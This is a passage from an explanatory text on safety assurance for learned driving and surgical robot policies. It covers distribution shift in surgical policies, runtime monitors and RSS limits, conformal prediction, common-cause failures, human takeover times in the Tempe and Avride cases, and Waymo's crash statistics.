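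Reading the code does not help much either, because the program that runs a neural network is short and the network's behaviour depends on numbers set during training. One general-purpose robot policy, π0, has about 3.5 billion of them, according to *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). No reviewer could read those numbers and conclude that the robot will avoid injuring the bile duct. It is also hard to tell how to change a model to correct a fault found in testing.

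Errors also cluster in unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a robot fails in 1 in 10,000 familiar operations and half of unfamiliar ones, and 1 in 1,000 operations is unfamiliar. It then fails in about 6 of every 10,000 operations, and about five of those six failures occur in unfamiliar operations. A trial of 500 operations has a 61% chance of including no unfamiliar ones.

A policy's own mistakes can lead to unfamiliar inputs. A small steering error puts the car where no human demonstrator drove. The policy's next action is then less reliable, and the error can grow. Recovery demonstrations like those recorded for SRT-H help, but only with mistakes the developers thought to record.

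### From a suture pad to pig tissue

*SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) measured how badly surgical policies do on unfamiliar tissue. The team used demonstrations on a suture pad to train policies of three designs to pick up a needle, and demonstrations on an artificial gallbladder to train them to cut a clipped duct or artery. Some policies also learned from surgical videos. Each policy made 20 attempts in each setting, and the table gives the range across policies.

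| Task and setting | Success without video | Success with video |
|---|---|---|
| Needle, suture pad | 60–95% | 50–95% |
| Needle, pig liver and gallbladder | 0–45% | 25–70% |
| Needle, chicken breast with fake blood | 0–35% | 5–45% |
| Cutting, artificial gallbladder | 50–80% | 65–85% |
| Cutting, normal gallbladder tissue | 0–20% | 35–70% |
| Cutting, abnormal gallbladder tissue | 10–25% | 20–50% |

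One policy picked up the needle in 19 of 20 attempts on the suture pad but in none of 20 on pig tissue, so an engineer who saw only the suture pad result would have had no warning that the policy would fail on tissue.

In six matched pairs of policies, adding 500 video clips raised the average success rate on pig tissue by 29 percentage points. The clips did not record how the instruments had moved, so the team estimated the movements from the images. When the team replaced those estimates with zeros, most of the benefit disappeared.

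Doubling the number of suture-pad demonstrations from 500 to 1,000 slightly improved results on the pad, but successes on pig tissue fell from 11 in 60 attempts to 5 in 60. Chance could explain that fall, but there was no sign that the extra demonstrations improved performance on tissue.

The gain in cutting is less general than it looks because the normal test tissue resembled the tissue in the cutting videos, which came from ImitateCholec, the pig-gallbladder recordings that SRT-H's developers had published. The policies did worse on abnormal tissue, in which the duct and artery had swapped places or were not fully exposed, and the best policies succeeded in only 10 of 20 attempts. Policies trained without video sometimes approached the wrong tube.

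A change of background alone can make a learned policy fail more often. Wang and colleagues trained four policies to grasp a surgical thread on a pad surrounded by a blue drape. With the drape in place, the policies' success rates ranged from 50% to 75% over 20 attempts each. When the team removed the drape and exposed the cluttered table, the rates fell to between 10% and 50%. The two policies built on networks pretrained on large collections of images and text each dropped 25 percentage points, while the two trained from scratch dropped 40 and 55.

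All these policies fail far too often to be used on patients, so the studies do not measure rare failures. But they show that a policy's measured success rate may no longer hold after a change too small to trouble a person.

### Three placements

A developer can limit how much of the safety case rests on the learned part.

| Placement | Current example | What the safety argument relies on |
|---|---|---|
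| Learned perception, hand-written planning | Automatic emergency braking | Tests of perception, plus review of the planning code |
| End-to-end policy inside hand-written limits | Waymo, in part | Verified limits, plus tests of the policy |
| End-to-end policy without such limits | Tesla | Mainly tests of the whole system |

In a typical emergency-braking system, a network finds pedestrians in camera images and hand-written code decides whether to brake. Engineers can review the braking code as usual, but it doesn't help if the network misses the pedestrian. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) sets out a safety case for the learned part of such a system.

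An end-to-end policy turns sensor data directly into driving actions. Its developer can add a separate layer that blocks any action outside fixed limits. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which a generative model proposes trajectories and a separate onboard layer verifies them. But Waymo (2026) calls that layer "AI-based", so at least part of it may be learned, and a learned checker needs its own requirements, data and tests. The appendix robot tested on rabbits had a simpler limit, on the position of its joints.

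Tesla's driving system is the clearest example of an end-to-end policy whose safety argument rests mainly on testing. One large network takes in camera images and other sensor data and produces the next driving action, with no separate perception stage. In surgery, the evidence for SRT-H likewise consists of its trials.

### The case for end-to-end learning

Tesla used to work with separate modules and gave them up, although they were easier to debug. Teslarati, a news site that follows the company, reports the reasons that Tesla vice president Ashok Elluswamy has given. His argument runs roughly as follows:

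1. Driving involves many small value judgements, such as whether to enter an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle.
2. Programmers would struggle to write a rule for each one, but human driving contains examples of them all.
3. Training one network from sensors to controls improves every part for the sake of the final action.
4. With enough data, such a network will therefore drive better than a set of modules.

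The third step is probably the strongest. A perception module might report "dog, 12 metres ahead" and discard the posture that shows the dog is about to run. A single network can use that posture without anyone having defined a category for it.

The second step is weaker where safety matters most. Unless its developers select and correct the data, a network that imitates human drivers learns their common behaviour well, including speeding and following too closely. It learns badly how to respond to rare events, such as a child running into the road, because ordinary driving contains very few examples of them.

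The assurance objection would apply even if end-to-end cars drove better. Waymo argues that it is hard to understand how a full end-to-end system reaches its decisions. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, adds that even the best AI models hallucinate. Waymo and Tesla are competitors, and each is defending its own design.

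Still, the objection has a practical basis. If a car has a separate perception module, its developer can assign that module a share of the car's permitted failure rate and test the module on millions of recorded images. With a single network, the developer can directly test only the driving. Engineers can train the network to display the pedestrians it detects, but a correct display does not prove that the steering used those detections.

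The Cruise accident supports both sides. The car's separate step for classifying collisions did not prevent the accident, but investigators could trace the accident to that step, and Cruise could change the car's response. If an end-to-end car had a similar accident, investigators might find no such step to correct.

Developers of end-to-end cars have fewer ways to argue about rare failures before release, though this does not show that the cars are more dangerous. If developers rely on testing alone, they need 275 million miles without a death to show that the cars match the human death rate, and retraining the network puts much of that evidence in doubt.

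### The evidence that ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS require

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the car industry's guidance on AI in safety-related functions. It sets out principles for a project-specific safety argument, with chapters on requirements, data, verification and measures during operation. It gives no detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptably low, because uses of AI vary too widely and the technology changes too quickly. ISO already lists it for revision.

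*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) says the guidance assumes that the developer has already divided the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, this assumption does not hold for cars that drive themselves but still need a person to take over on request. Without those error rates, a developer could follow the guidance and still not know what rate of missed pedestrians is acceptable.

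It also fits some kinds of AI better than others. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies it with ISO 26262 to software that estimates a battery's charge without complex sensors. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds it incomplete for large language models in vehicles. One hazard in that paper is late steering caused by the model's slow response.

AMLAS, the method that Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, is free and more specific. It takes the developer through six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The main evidence, with invented examples for the gallbladder robot, is as follows:

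| Evidence | What AMLAS requires | Gallbladder robot |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Measurable targets for each output that affects safety | Chooses the wrong duct in no more than 3 of 1,000 operations, even with blood in view |
| Data requirements | Relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data | Enough inflamed gallbladders, with labels that several surgeons agree on |
| Training record | Key decisions and the reasons for them | Why the team chose this network and this threshold for stopping |
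| Verification | Independent tests on data hidden from the developers | Difficult recordings from another hospital |
| Limits of use | Recorded assumptions, checks that they hold, and a response if they don't | No cut unless the dye is visible |

Complete data are hard to collect even for a simple task. Hawkins and colleagues describe a system that recognises 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. By the rule of three, to show an error rate below 1% in every combination, the system would have to classify 300 images of each without an error, or about 5 million images in total. Developers therefore have to argue that some gaps do not matter.

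Accurate labels can matter as much as more data. In one study that Hawkins and colleagues cite, a model for reading eye scans made 30% fewer errors after three specialists settled the labels by discussion instead of majority vote. Surgeons labeling images for a gallbladder robot are most likely to disagree on the hard ones.

The training record shows how the team made its choices and may expose a careless one, but it can't show what the policy will do. Verification is more informative, provided the developers never see the test data. If they do, they can adjust the model until it passes those examples without fixing the general fault. Under AMLAS, testers should also look for realistic ways to make the model fail.

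Engineers can prove some properties of a network mathematically, but few of these correspond to real hazards. For example, they might prove that no small change in the brightness of individual pixels alters the network's answer for one image. Hawkins and colleagues observe that such a proof provides little evidence of how the network will perform in rain.

The paper's example of a limit of use is a pedestrian detector approved only for daylight. The car measures the light and hands control to a human driver when it gets too dark. A driverless taxi has no one to take over, so it would need another safe response, such as stopping out of traffic.

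AMLAS was written mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. An end-to-end policy that imitates recorded driving roughly fits this description, but one that learns by trial and error does not. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method to policies trained by trial and error, using the example of a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without colliding with anything.

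### The Simplex pattern

A runtime monitor is a separate component that watches the main controller and overrides it when a limit is about to be broken. The best-known design is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. It has three parts:

1. A complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify.
2. A simple controller that performs modestly and that engineers can verify.
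3. A switch that hands control to the simple controller while it can still keep the machine safe.

The timing of the switch is critical. Suppose a taxi travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph) takes 0.2 seconds to begin braking, then slows at 6 metres per second squared. It needs about 22 metres to stop. If the switch acts when an obstacle is 22 metres ahead, the taxi stops just in time. If the switch acts half a second later, to give the learned policy time to react, the taxi hits the obstacle at about 21 mph.

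The pattern also needs a safe fallback, which is harder to find in some situations. A taxi can usually brake to a stop, but stopping on a railway crossing is dangerous. A surgical robot can usually freeze, but freezing is unsafe when its scissors are halfway through an artery, so the monitor would have to allow or block the cut before the blades start to close.

### Following distances and forbidden regions

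Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) is a set of hand-written limits for cars. Three researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, published it in 2017. It turns rules such as "do not hit the car in front" into formulas. The minimum following distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

where v is the speed of the car behind, w is the speed of the car in front, and ρ is the response time of the car behind. The formula assumes that the car behind accelerates at up to a during the response time and then brakes at b or harder, while the car in front brakes no harder than B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

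Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (45 mph), with a response time of half a second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres

A monitor can calculate this minimum gap many times a second and brake whenever the actual gap is shorter. Unlike time to collision, the formula classifies two cars travelling at 70 mph one metre apart as dangerous, because with the same settings it requires a gap of 85 metres.

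If every car obeys the rules and the assumptions hold, the rear car cannot hit the one in front. The safety case needs separate evidence for those assumptions. If worn tyres reduce the rear car's braking from 4 to 3 metres per second squared, it needs a gap of 59 metres, and the monitor will accept one that is 19 metres too short. Cautious settings reduce this risk but lengthen every gap, and other drivers may then keep cutting in. The formula also does not account for vehicles that the sensors have missed.

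In surgery, the equivalent limit is a forbidden region, a volume that the instrument may not enter. Some robots for knee replacement already stop or resist the surgeon when the saw reaches the edge of the planned cut. The bile duct is harder to protect because it moves. A margin around it might need 3 millimetres for error in locating the duct, 2 for tissue movement since the last image and 1 for the distance the scissors travel while stopping. If the cystic duct is short, the right place to cut it may lie inside this 6-millimetre margin.

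The monitor also needs the position of the scissors. If it uses the robot's joint sensors, a faulty sensor can give both the controller and the monitor the wrong position. Locating the scissors from video would avoid this problem but would be much less precise. When Chen and colleagues estimated the position of curved scissors from video, the average error was 9.5 millimetres, which is more than the width of a normal bile duct.

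### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor compares each input with the training data and stops the machine if the difference is too large. It would probably have detected the missing blue drape in Wang and colleagues' experiment, because most of the background had changed.

But a dangerous input can look familiar. When the duct and artery have swapped places, each tube may look ordinary, and only their arrangement is unusual. A network's confidence is not a reliable warning either, because it can be high even when the network is wrong about an input unlike any in its training data.

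False alarms limit how sensitive such a monitor can be. A monitor that checks ten images a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million raises a false alarm, the car will stop needlessly about once every 28 hours. If the policy makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, there would be about 360 false alarms for every real one. Each needless stop carries some risk of a rear-end crash.

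### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction turns a network's single answer into a list of possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the list includes the right one. For a network that identifies ducts, it works like this:

1. Set aside n labelled images that played no part in training.
2. Score each one by how little probability the network gave to the correct label.
3. Choose an error rate α, and find the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 images and an error rate of 1%, that is the 990th.
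4. For a new image, list every label whose score is no higher than this threshold.

The list will include the correct label with probability at least 1 − α, here 99%. This holds even if the network is poor, although the lists will then be longer. A robot could use the method by cutting only when the list contains "cystic duct" and nothing else.

The guarantee holds only if the new image comes from the same mix of conditions as the images set aside, so it no longer applies at a hospital with different patients or cameras. It is also an average over all images. Suppose 5% of patients have a badly inflamed gallbladder, and the list is right for only 80% of them but always right for everyone else. The list is then right 99% of the time overall, so the guarantee holds even though the robot gets a wrong list for one in five of the patients with bad inflammation.

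The error rate among actual cuts can also exceed 1%. If the robot stops whenever a list contains several labels, and half the lists do, all the wrong lists could be in the other half, so up to 2% of the robot's cuts could be wrong.

Developers can calibrate the method separately for inflamed gallbladders, which restores the guarantee for that group. They then need at least 99 examples from the group for an error rate of 1%, and 9,999 for one in 10,000. They also have to know in advance which groups matter. Without further assumptions, no method can give a useful guarantee of this kind for every individual image.

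### When the policy and the monitor fail together

Suppose a driving policy makes a dangerous error 10⁻⁴ times per hour, or once in 10,000 hours, and a monitor misses 1% of those errors. If the policy and the monitor fail independently, the rate of uncaught errors is

10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per hour

Now suppose that 5% of the policy's errors have a cause that always defeats the monitor too, such as low sun that blinds the cameras both rely on. The monitor still misses 1% of the rest:

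10⁻⁴ × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

At 30 mph, the common-cause failures shorten the average distance between uncaught errors from 30 million miles to about 5 million. 

The hypothetical taxi budget allowed the car to miss a pedestrian in its path 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour. If all these errors were missed pedestrians, the car would meet that limit assuming independence, but would more than double it once the shared causes were included.

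Improving the monitor would barely help. If it missed only 0.1% of the other errors instead of 1%, the total would fall from about 6 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.1 × 10⁻⁶. To meet the limit with the original monitor, the developer would have to reduce the proportion of errors due to shared causes from 5% to about 1.7%.

Repeating a check has the same weakness. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that is right in 80% of images and takes a majority vote over several consecutive frames. If the errors were independent, a vote over five frames would be right 94% of the time. But frames a fraction of a second apart show the same person in the same clothes, and if the clothes confuse the detector, it may be wrong in all five.

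Shared causes of failure can include a sensor, a map, a power supply, a set of training recordings or a mistaken belief among the engineers. A monitor with its own sensor and hand-written rules avoids several of these, but a second network trained on the same recordings avoids few of them, even if it runs on a separate computer.

A developer needs real errors to show that shared causes are rare. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than 2.7% of the policy's errors, the developer would need about 110 errors, and the monitor would have to catch them all. If the policy makes one error per 10,000 hours, collecting that many would take 1.1 million hours, or 33 million miles. Even a monitor that missed just 1% of errors would have only a one-in-three chance of catching all 110. Simulation can produce errors much faster, but it will reveal a shared cause only if the developer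 has modeled that cause.

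## Relying on a human to catch the failure

Many developers use a person as a runtime monitor. A test driver sits at the wheel of a robotaxi, or a surgeon watches the robot cut, and the developer argues that this person will step in before a failure does harm. As with any other claim in the safety case, the developer needs evidence, in this case of how often the supervisor would notice a dangerous failure and whether they would still have time to prevent the harm.

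### The time a rescue takes

To rescue the machine, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and act. The machine then takes time to respond, for example to brake. The rescue works only if

noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + machine response < time until harm

Simple reaction time is only a small part of the time a person needs to respond to a failure. *Smart Sensing and Adaptive Reasoning for Enabling Industrial Robots* quotes 0.25 seconds for something seen and 0.17 seconds for a sound, but a driver also has to work out what the sound means.

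Takeover time is a more useful measure. It runs from the car's request for help to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on the subject. Across 520 cases from published research, the average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 cases from four car manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. Drivers' ages, their other activities and the urgency of the situation differed between studies, so no single figure applies to every car.

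Drivers taking over from an automated system need time to regain control after they first move the wheel or pedal. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* timed the two stages separately in 540 takeovers. Drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and another 3.89 to regain control, about seven seconds in all. The slowest took 21.2 seconds for the second stage alone. A system that allowed only the average seven seconds would leave many drivers without enough time. But if the warning comes much earlier, drivers may take it for a false alarm, as Liang and colleagues note.

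*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests in which two cars reached the limits of their steering systems and asked the driver to take over about half a second before leaving the lane. A driver who waited for that request would almost certainly be too late to keep the car in its lane.

### Who is supervising

"Human oversight" can mean several very different jobs:

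| Role | What the person does | What starts a rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Sits at the wheel and watches the car drive | The driver notices a problem, often without a warning |
| Remote assistant | Answers the car's questions from elsewhere but does not drive it | The car asks for help |
| Surgeon at the console | Controls the instruments continuously | The surgeon changes or stops their own movement |
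| Surgeon watching an autonomous step | Approves a plan and watches the robot carry it out | The surgeon notices a problem, or the robot stops |

A remote assistant might tell a stopped taxi which way to go around a closed lane, but can't prevent an imminent crash. If the assistant took ten seconds to open the camera images, understand the scene and reply, a car travelling at 30 mph would cover 134 metres in that time. The car therefore has to recognise that it needs help and wait somewhere safe. Jones, in *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes*, reports that federal agencies are investigating Waymo over manoeuvres such as passing a stopped school bus. If a car is unsure whether it may pass one, an assistant helps only if the car asks and the answer is right.

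Remote surgical instructors can have more direct control. *Ensuring communication redundancy and establishing a telementoring system for robotic telesurgery* describes gallbladder removals with two linked consoles, which let a distant instructor take over from the local surgeon. Local surgeons made 0.92 errors on average and remote instructors 0.42, a difference that could be due to chance. The connection has to be fast, because instructors in *Effects of communication delay in the dual cockpit remote robotic surgery system* found it difficult to guide the operator once the delay reached 0.15 seconds.

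The surgeon's job changes as the robot becomes more autonomous. Lee and colleagues use a scale of five levels:

| Level | What the robot does | Robots the FDA cleared, 2015–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
| 2. Task autonomy | Performs preprogrammed actions within one task | 4 |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Plans for the individual patient and carries out the plan under supervision | 3 |
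| 4. High autonomy | Makes and revises its own decisions under supervision | 0 |
| 5. Full autonomy | Operates without a surgeon | 0 |

At levels 2 and 3, the surgeon reviews the robot's proposed actions and decides which it should carry out. Lee and colleagues think this review may be enough for today's robots but not for more autonomous ones. They found clinical test data for only 19 of the 49 robots, though these included all three at level 3.

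According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, a level 2 robot depends on the surgeon to recognise and solve unexpected problems. From level 3 upwards, the robot must either solve them itself or hand over to the surgeon. The robot's reaction time then matters too, because a late request for help leaves the surgeon less time to respond.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one operator at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds. These times come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

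| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The car detects the woman but does not classify her as a pedestrian |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver could be expected to see her |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency but holds back its response for a second in case of a false alarm |
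| 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

The alarm came too late for the operator to respond, since people need almost 0.2 seconds just to begin reacting to a sound. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Uber's own software was designed to leave hard braking to the operator when braking could only make a crash less severe.

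An attentive operator would probably have had enough time to stop. The NTSB calculated that the operator could have stopped the car by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve. This deadline is somewhat cautious, because the car left the curve 243 feet from the woman and needed about 70 feet to stop from 44 mph. Full braking could therefore have started as late as 2.7 seconds after the curve. A driver who responded in 1.14 seconds, the average in the manufacturers' cases, would have stopped well short of the woman. One who took 2.72 seconds, the average in published research, would have stopped almost exactly where she was. By the time the operator looked up, the car was too close for her to react and stop it.

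She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds on the same section of road. If dangerous failures occurred at random moments, she would have been looking down when about one in three of them began.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. About five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars. It had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. In the few reviews it made in the previous year, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, so it had good reason to doubt that its operators were always watching the road.

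### Sixteen crashes with a monitor aboard

In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, whose robotaxis carry Uber passengers in Dallas. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) cites 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with an operator in the driver's seat. Avride's cars changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for traffic ahead and hit stationary objects. The crashes damaged property and allegedly caused one minor injury. According to Carrier Management (2026), Avride replied that most of the crashes happened at low speed and that other road users triggered many of them.

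According to Jones, only one of the 16 crash records mentions a monitor trying to intervene. That is worrying, but the records don't show how often monitors intervene, because a successful rescue prevents the crash and so produces no crash report. A report may also leave out an attempt that failed. If Avride's monitors had prevented 144 crashes, they would have caught 90% of the dangerous failures, but only 20% if they had prevented four. To calculate the real figure, an investigator would need records of takeovers as well as crashes, and would have to work out which takeovers prevented a crash.

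Some of the failures may have been too sudden for any operator. In August, Avride recalled the software on 223 cars because it could steer them into a neighbouring lane without leaving a safe gap. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) states that these manoeuvres could leave the operator with "inadequate time to intervene effectively". The report lists 21 incidents under investigation, five more than NHTSA's opening document listed. According to the recall report, Avride had fixed the fault with software updates between January and March. It then added a collision warning for operators, but the report does not give the time between the warning and a collision.

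### Stopping a wrong cut

In surgery, the time available can be even shorter. Suppose the gallbladder robot moves its scissors towards the bile duct, and the mistake becomes visible half a second before the blades reach the duct. The blades take another half second to close, so the surgeon has one second to stop the cut. These times are invented.

*Detection of tactile-based error-related potentials (ErrPs) in human-robot interaction* gives a rough idea of how fast a person can respond to a robot's mistake. Eight volunteers wore a motorised brace that sometimes moved wrongly, and they took about 0.75 seconds on average to respond. If the robot needs another 0.2 seconds to stop, the total is 0.95 seconds, just within the limit. But the volunteers could feel the error, while a surgeon has to recognise the wrong duct on a screen, and if that takes even a tenth of a second longer, the total exceeds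 the limit.

Having a surgeon watch the robot is therefore weak protection against a wrong cut. If the robot instead stopped with its blades open and waited for approval, the surgeon would have as much time as necessary to decide.

If the robot has already cut an artery, the rescue may take much longer. A surgeon at the console may be able to clip the artery with the robot's instruments. If the team has to reach the patient directly, it must first detach the robot. In the emergency drills reported in *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, detaching the robot took an average of 20.8 seconds with a da Vinci robot and 41 seconds with another system.

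### How better machines make supervision harder

A reliable machine gives its supervisor little practice and little reason to pay attention. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as one of the "ironies of automation". The NTSB cited research from several industries in which people were worse at detecting failures when the failures were rare, and concluded that humans are very poor at monitoring automation. The Tempe operator had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

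Suppose a car makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles, and its safety driver misses 5% of these errors. If every missed error causes a crash, the car crashes once every 20,000 miles. Engineers then make the car ten times more reliable, but the driver, who now sees an error only once every 10,000 miles, begins to miss half of the errors. The car still crashes once every 20,000 miles. These figures are invented, but they show how a lapse in attention can cancel a large improvement in the car. Further improvement would eventually help, since at one error every 100,000 miles the car would crash less often even if the driver missed every error.

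Experience can also make people slower to step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), participants who knew a robot's behaviour gave it more time to solve its own problems. Waiting avoids needless interventions when the robot can recover, but it leaves the person less time to act when the robot can't.

### Giving the supervisor a better chance

After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and limited each person to four hours in the driver's seat per shift. It also installed a camera that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. Such a camera can detect someone watching television, but not someone who is looking at the road and thinking about something else.

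In surgery, surgeons can stay attentive more easily when they supervise short steps. The surgeon might watch the robot place one clip and check it before allowing the next. Approval matters most before a cut, but it can become a habit. If the robot chooses the wrong duct in 3 of 1,000 operations, the surgeon will see about 332 correct choices for each wrong one. The surgeon and the robot may also make the same mistake from the same camera image (a common-cause failure), so the approval screen should show separate evidence, such as the dye image.

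A robot can also ask for help when it is uncertain. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) tested this approach on a da Vinci research robot, because otherwise a person must watch constantly and predict the robot's next move. The approach works only for errors that make the robot uncertain, and Avride's recall report describes faulty manoeuvres that its software could carry out "with high confidence".

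Practice makes the response faster. In the surgical emergency drills, the teams took an average of 58.2 seconds to begin chest compressions in the first round and 31.8 seconds in the third. The drills did not include a robot error, and the teams knew an emergency was coming, so the drills tested how quickly people act more than how quickly they notice a problem.

Unannounced drills would also test whether the human notices a failure. Airport security systems insert fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage for this purpose. A surgical robot could occasionally propose a wrong cut with its scissors locked and record whether the surgeon rejected it. This would keep surgeons alert and measure how many mistakes they catch, although they might become less careful if they began to assume every odd proposal was a drill.

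### What a supervised record is worth

A test record with a supervisor aboard measures the machine and the person together. If the supervisor prevents a fraction c of the crashes that the machine would otherwise have had, then

unsupervised crash rate = supervised crash rate ÷ (1 − c)

This assumes that the supervisor causes no crashes. Driving 275 million miles without a death supports a claim that the supervised car is at least as safe as human drivers. The same record supports much weaker claims about the car alone:

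| Share of fatal crashes the safety driver prevents | Upper bound for the car alone, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.09 deaths |
| 50% | 2.2 |
| 90% | 10.9 |
| 99% | 109 |

The better a human supervisor is at catching failures, the less we can infer about the machine's own reliability from a clean safety record. But counting every takeover as a crash would usually make a car look far more dangerous than it is, since many takeovers are unnecessary.

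Counterfactual simulation tries to separate the necessary takeovers from the others:

1. Engineers load the recording of the drive up to the moment when the driver took over.
2. They let the car's software continue from there in a simulator.
3. They repeat the run many times with different behaviour by other road users, since nobody knows what those people would have done.
4. They record the share of runs that end in a crash and how severe each crash would be.
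5. They add these shares to the number of real crashes.

Suppose a fleet has 2 crashes and 400 takeovers in a million miles. Simulating the drives without the takeovers shows that 380 takeovers were unnecessary, and that the other 20 cases lead to a crash in 40% of runs on average. The estimate for the unsupervised car is 2 + 20 × 0.4 = 10 crashes, five times the number in the test record. The simulated collisions in Waymo's 2020 safety data came from this kind of analysis.

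The Tempe investigation shows how much such results depend on assumptions. Volvo simulated what its emergency braking would have done if Uber had left it on. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Because Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed, the 85% avoidance rate is not the probability that she would have survived.

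Simulating a takeover is also difficult because once the simulated car leaves the real car's path, the recorded camera images no longer match its position, and the simulator has to generate new ones. If those images are clearer than real ones, the software may detect a pedestrian it would have missed on the road, and the takeover will look unnecessary. The surgical video simulator tested in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* overestimated success in much the same way, so it would probably understate how often a surgeon's intervention prevented harm.

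A developer can test how well a surgeon catches the robot's errors by using animal tissue instead of a simulator. The surgeon presses a button when they would have stopped the robot, but the robot carries on. The team can then see which stops would have prevented a wrong cut, which would have been unnecessary, and which wrong cuts the surgeon failed to notice.

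## Judging the record of machines in use

Once a machine is in service, its operating record grows much faster than any test record, and other people publish rates based on it. The same record can support both reassuring and alarming headlines. A reader checking a published rate needs to know which events the analyst counted, how much operation the count covers, which people the analyst compared the machine with, and how much the result could have varied by chance.

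### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo publishes its crash record online and updates it as federal crash data appear. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes involving any injury.

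Waymo had 55 fewer severe crashes than its human benchmark, a reduction of 94.8%. This means human drivers would have had about 58 severe crashes, and Waymo had 3. The rates for individual cities imply that two of the three were in San Francisco and one was in Phoenix.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
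| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals come from the Poisson distribution. A fleet that averaged 0.62 severe crashes over 271.3 million miles would have a 2.5% chance of three or more, and a fleet that averaged 8.77 would have a 2.5% chance of three or fewer. These averages give a range of 0.002 to 0.032 severe crashes per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. The intervals treat the human rate as exact, which makes little difference because that rate is based on billions of miles.

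Even the least favourable end of the range is a large improvement. But the estimate rests on only three crashes, so one more would reduce the improvement to 93%, and three more would reduce it to 90%.

Some severe crashes may be counted late, because Waymo needs the police report to count a crash as severe and marks it "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. In June 2026 a speeding SUV hit a Waymo taxi that was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona. An ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries, according to the federal crash report in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Whether this counts as a severe crash depends on how the police graded the driver's injuries.

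In an earlier edition of the data, which runs to the end of 2025, Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles and had about three severe crashes, against 38 expected from human drivers. The later edition has the same total, so Waymo's cars added none in the next 100.6 million miles, in which human drivers would have had about 20. This doesn't prove that the cars improved, because at their earlier rate there was a 17% chance of adding none.

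### Building the human benchmark

Waymo takes its crash rates for human drivers from police records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then weights the rates by location, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones.

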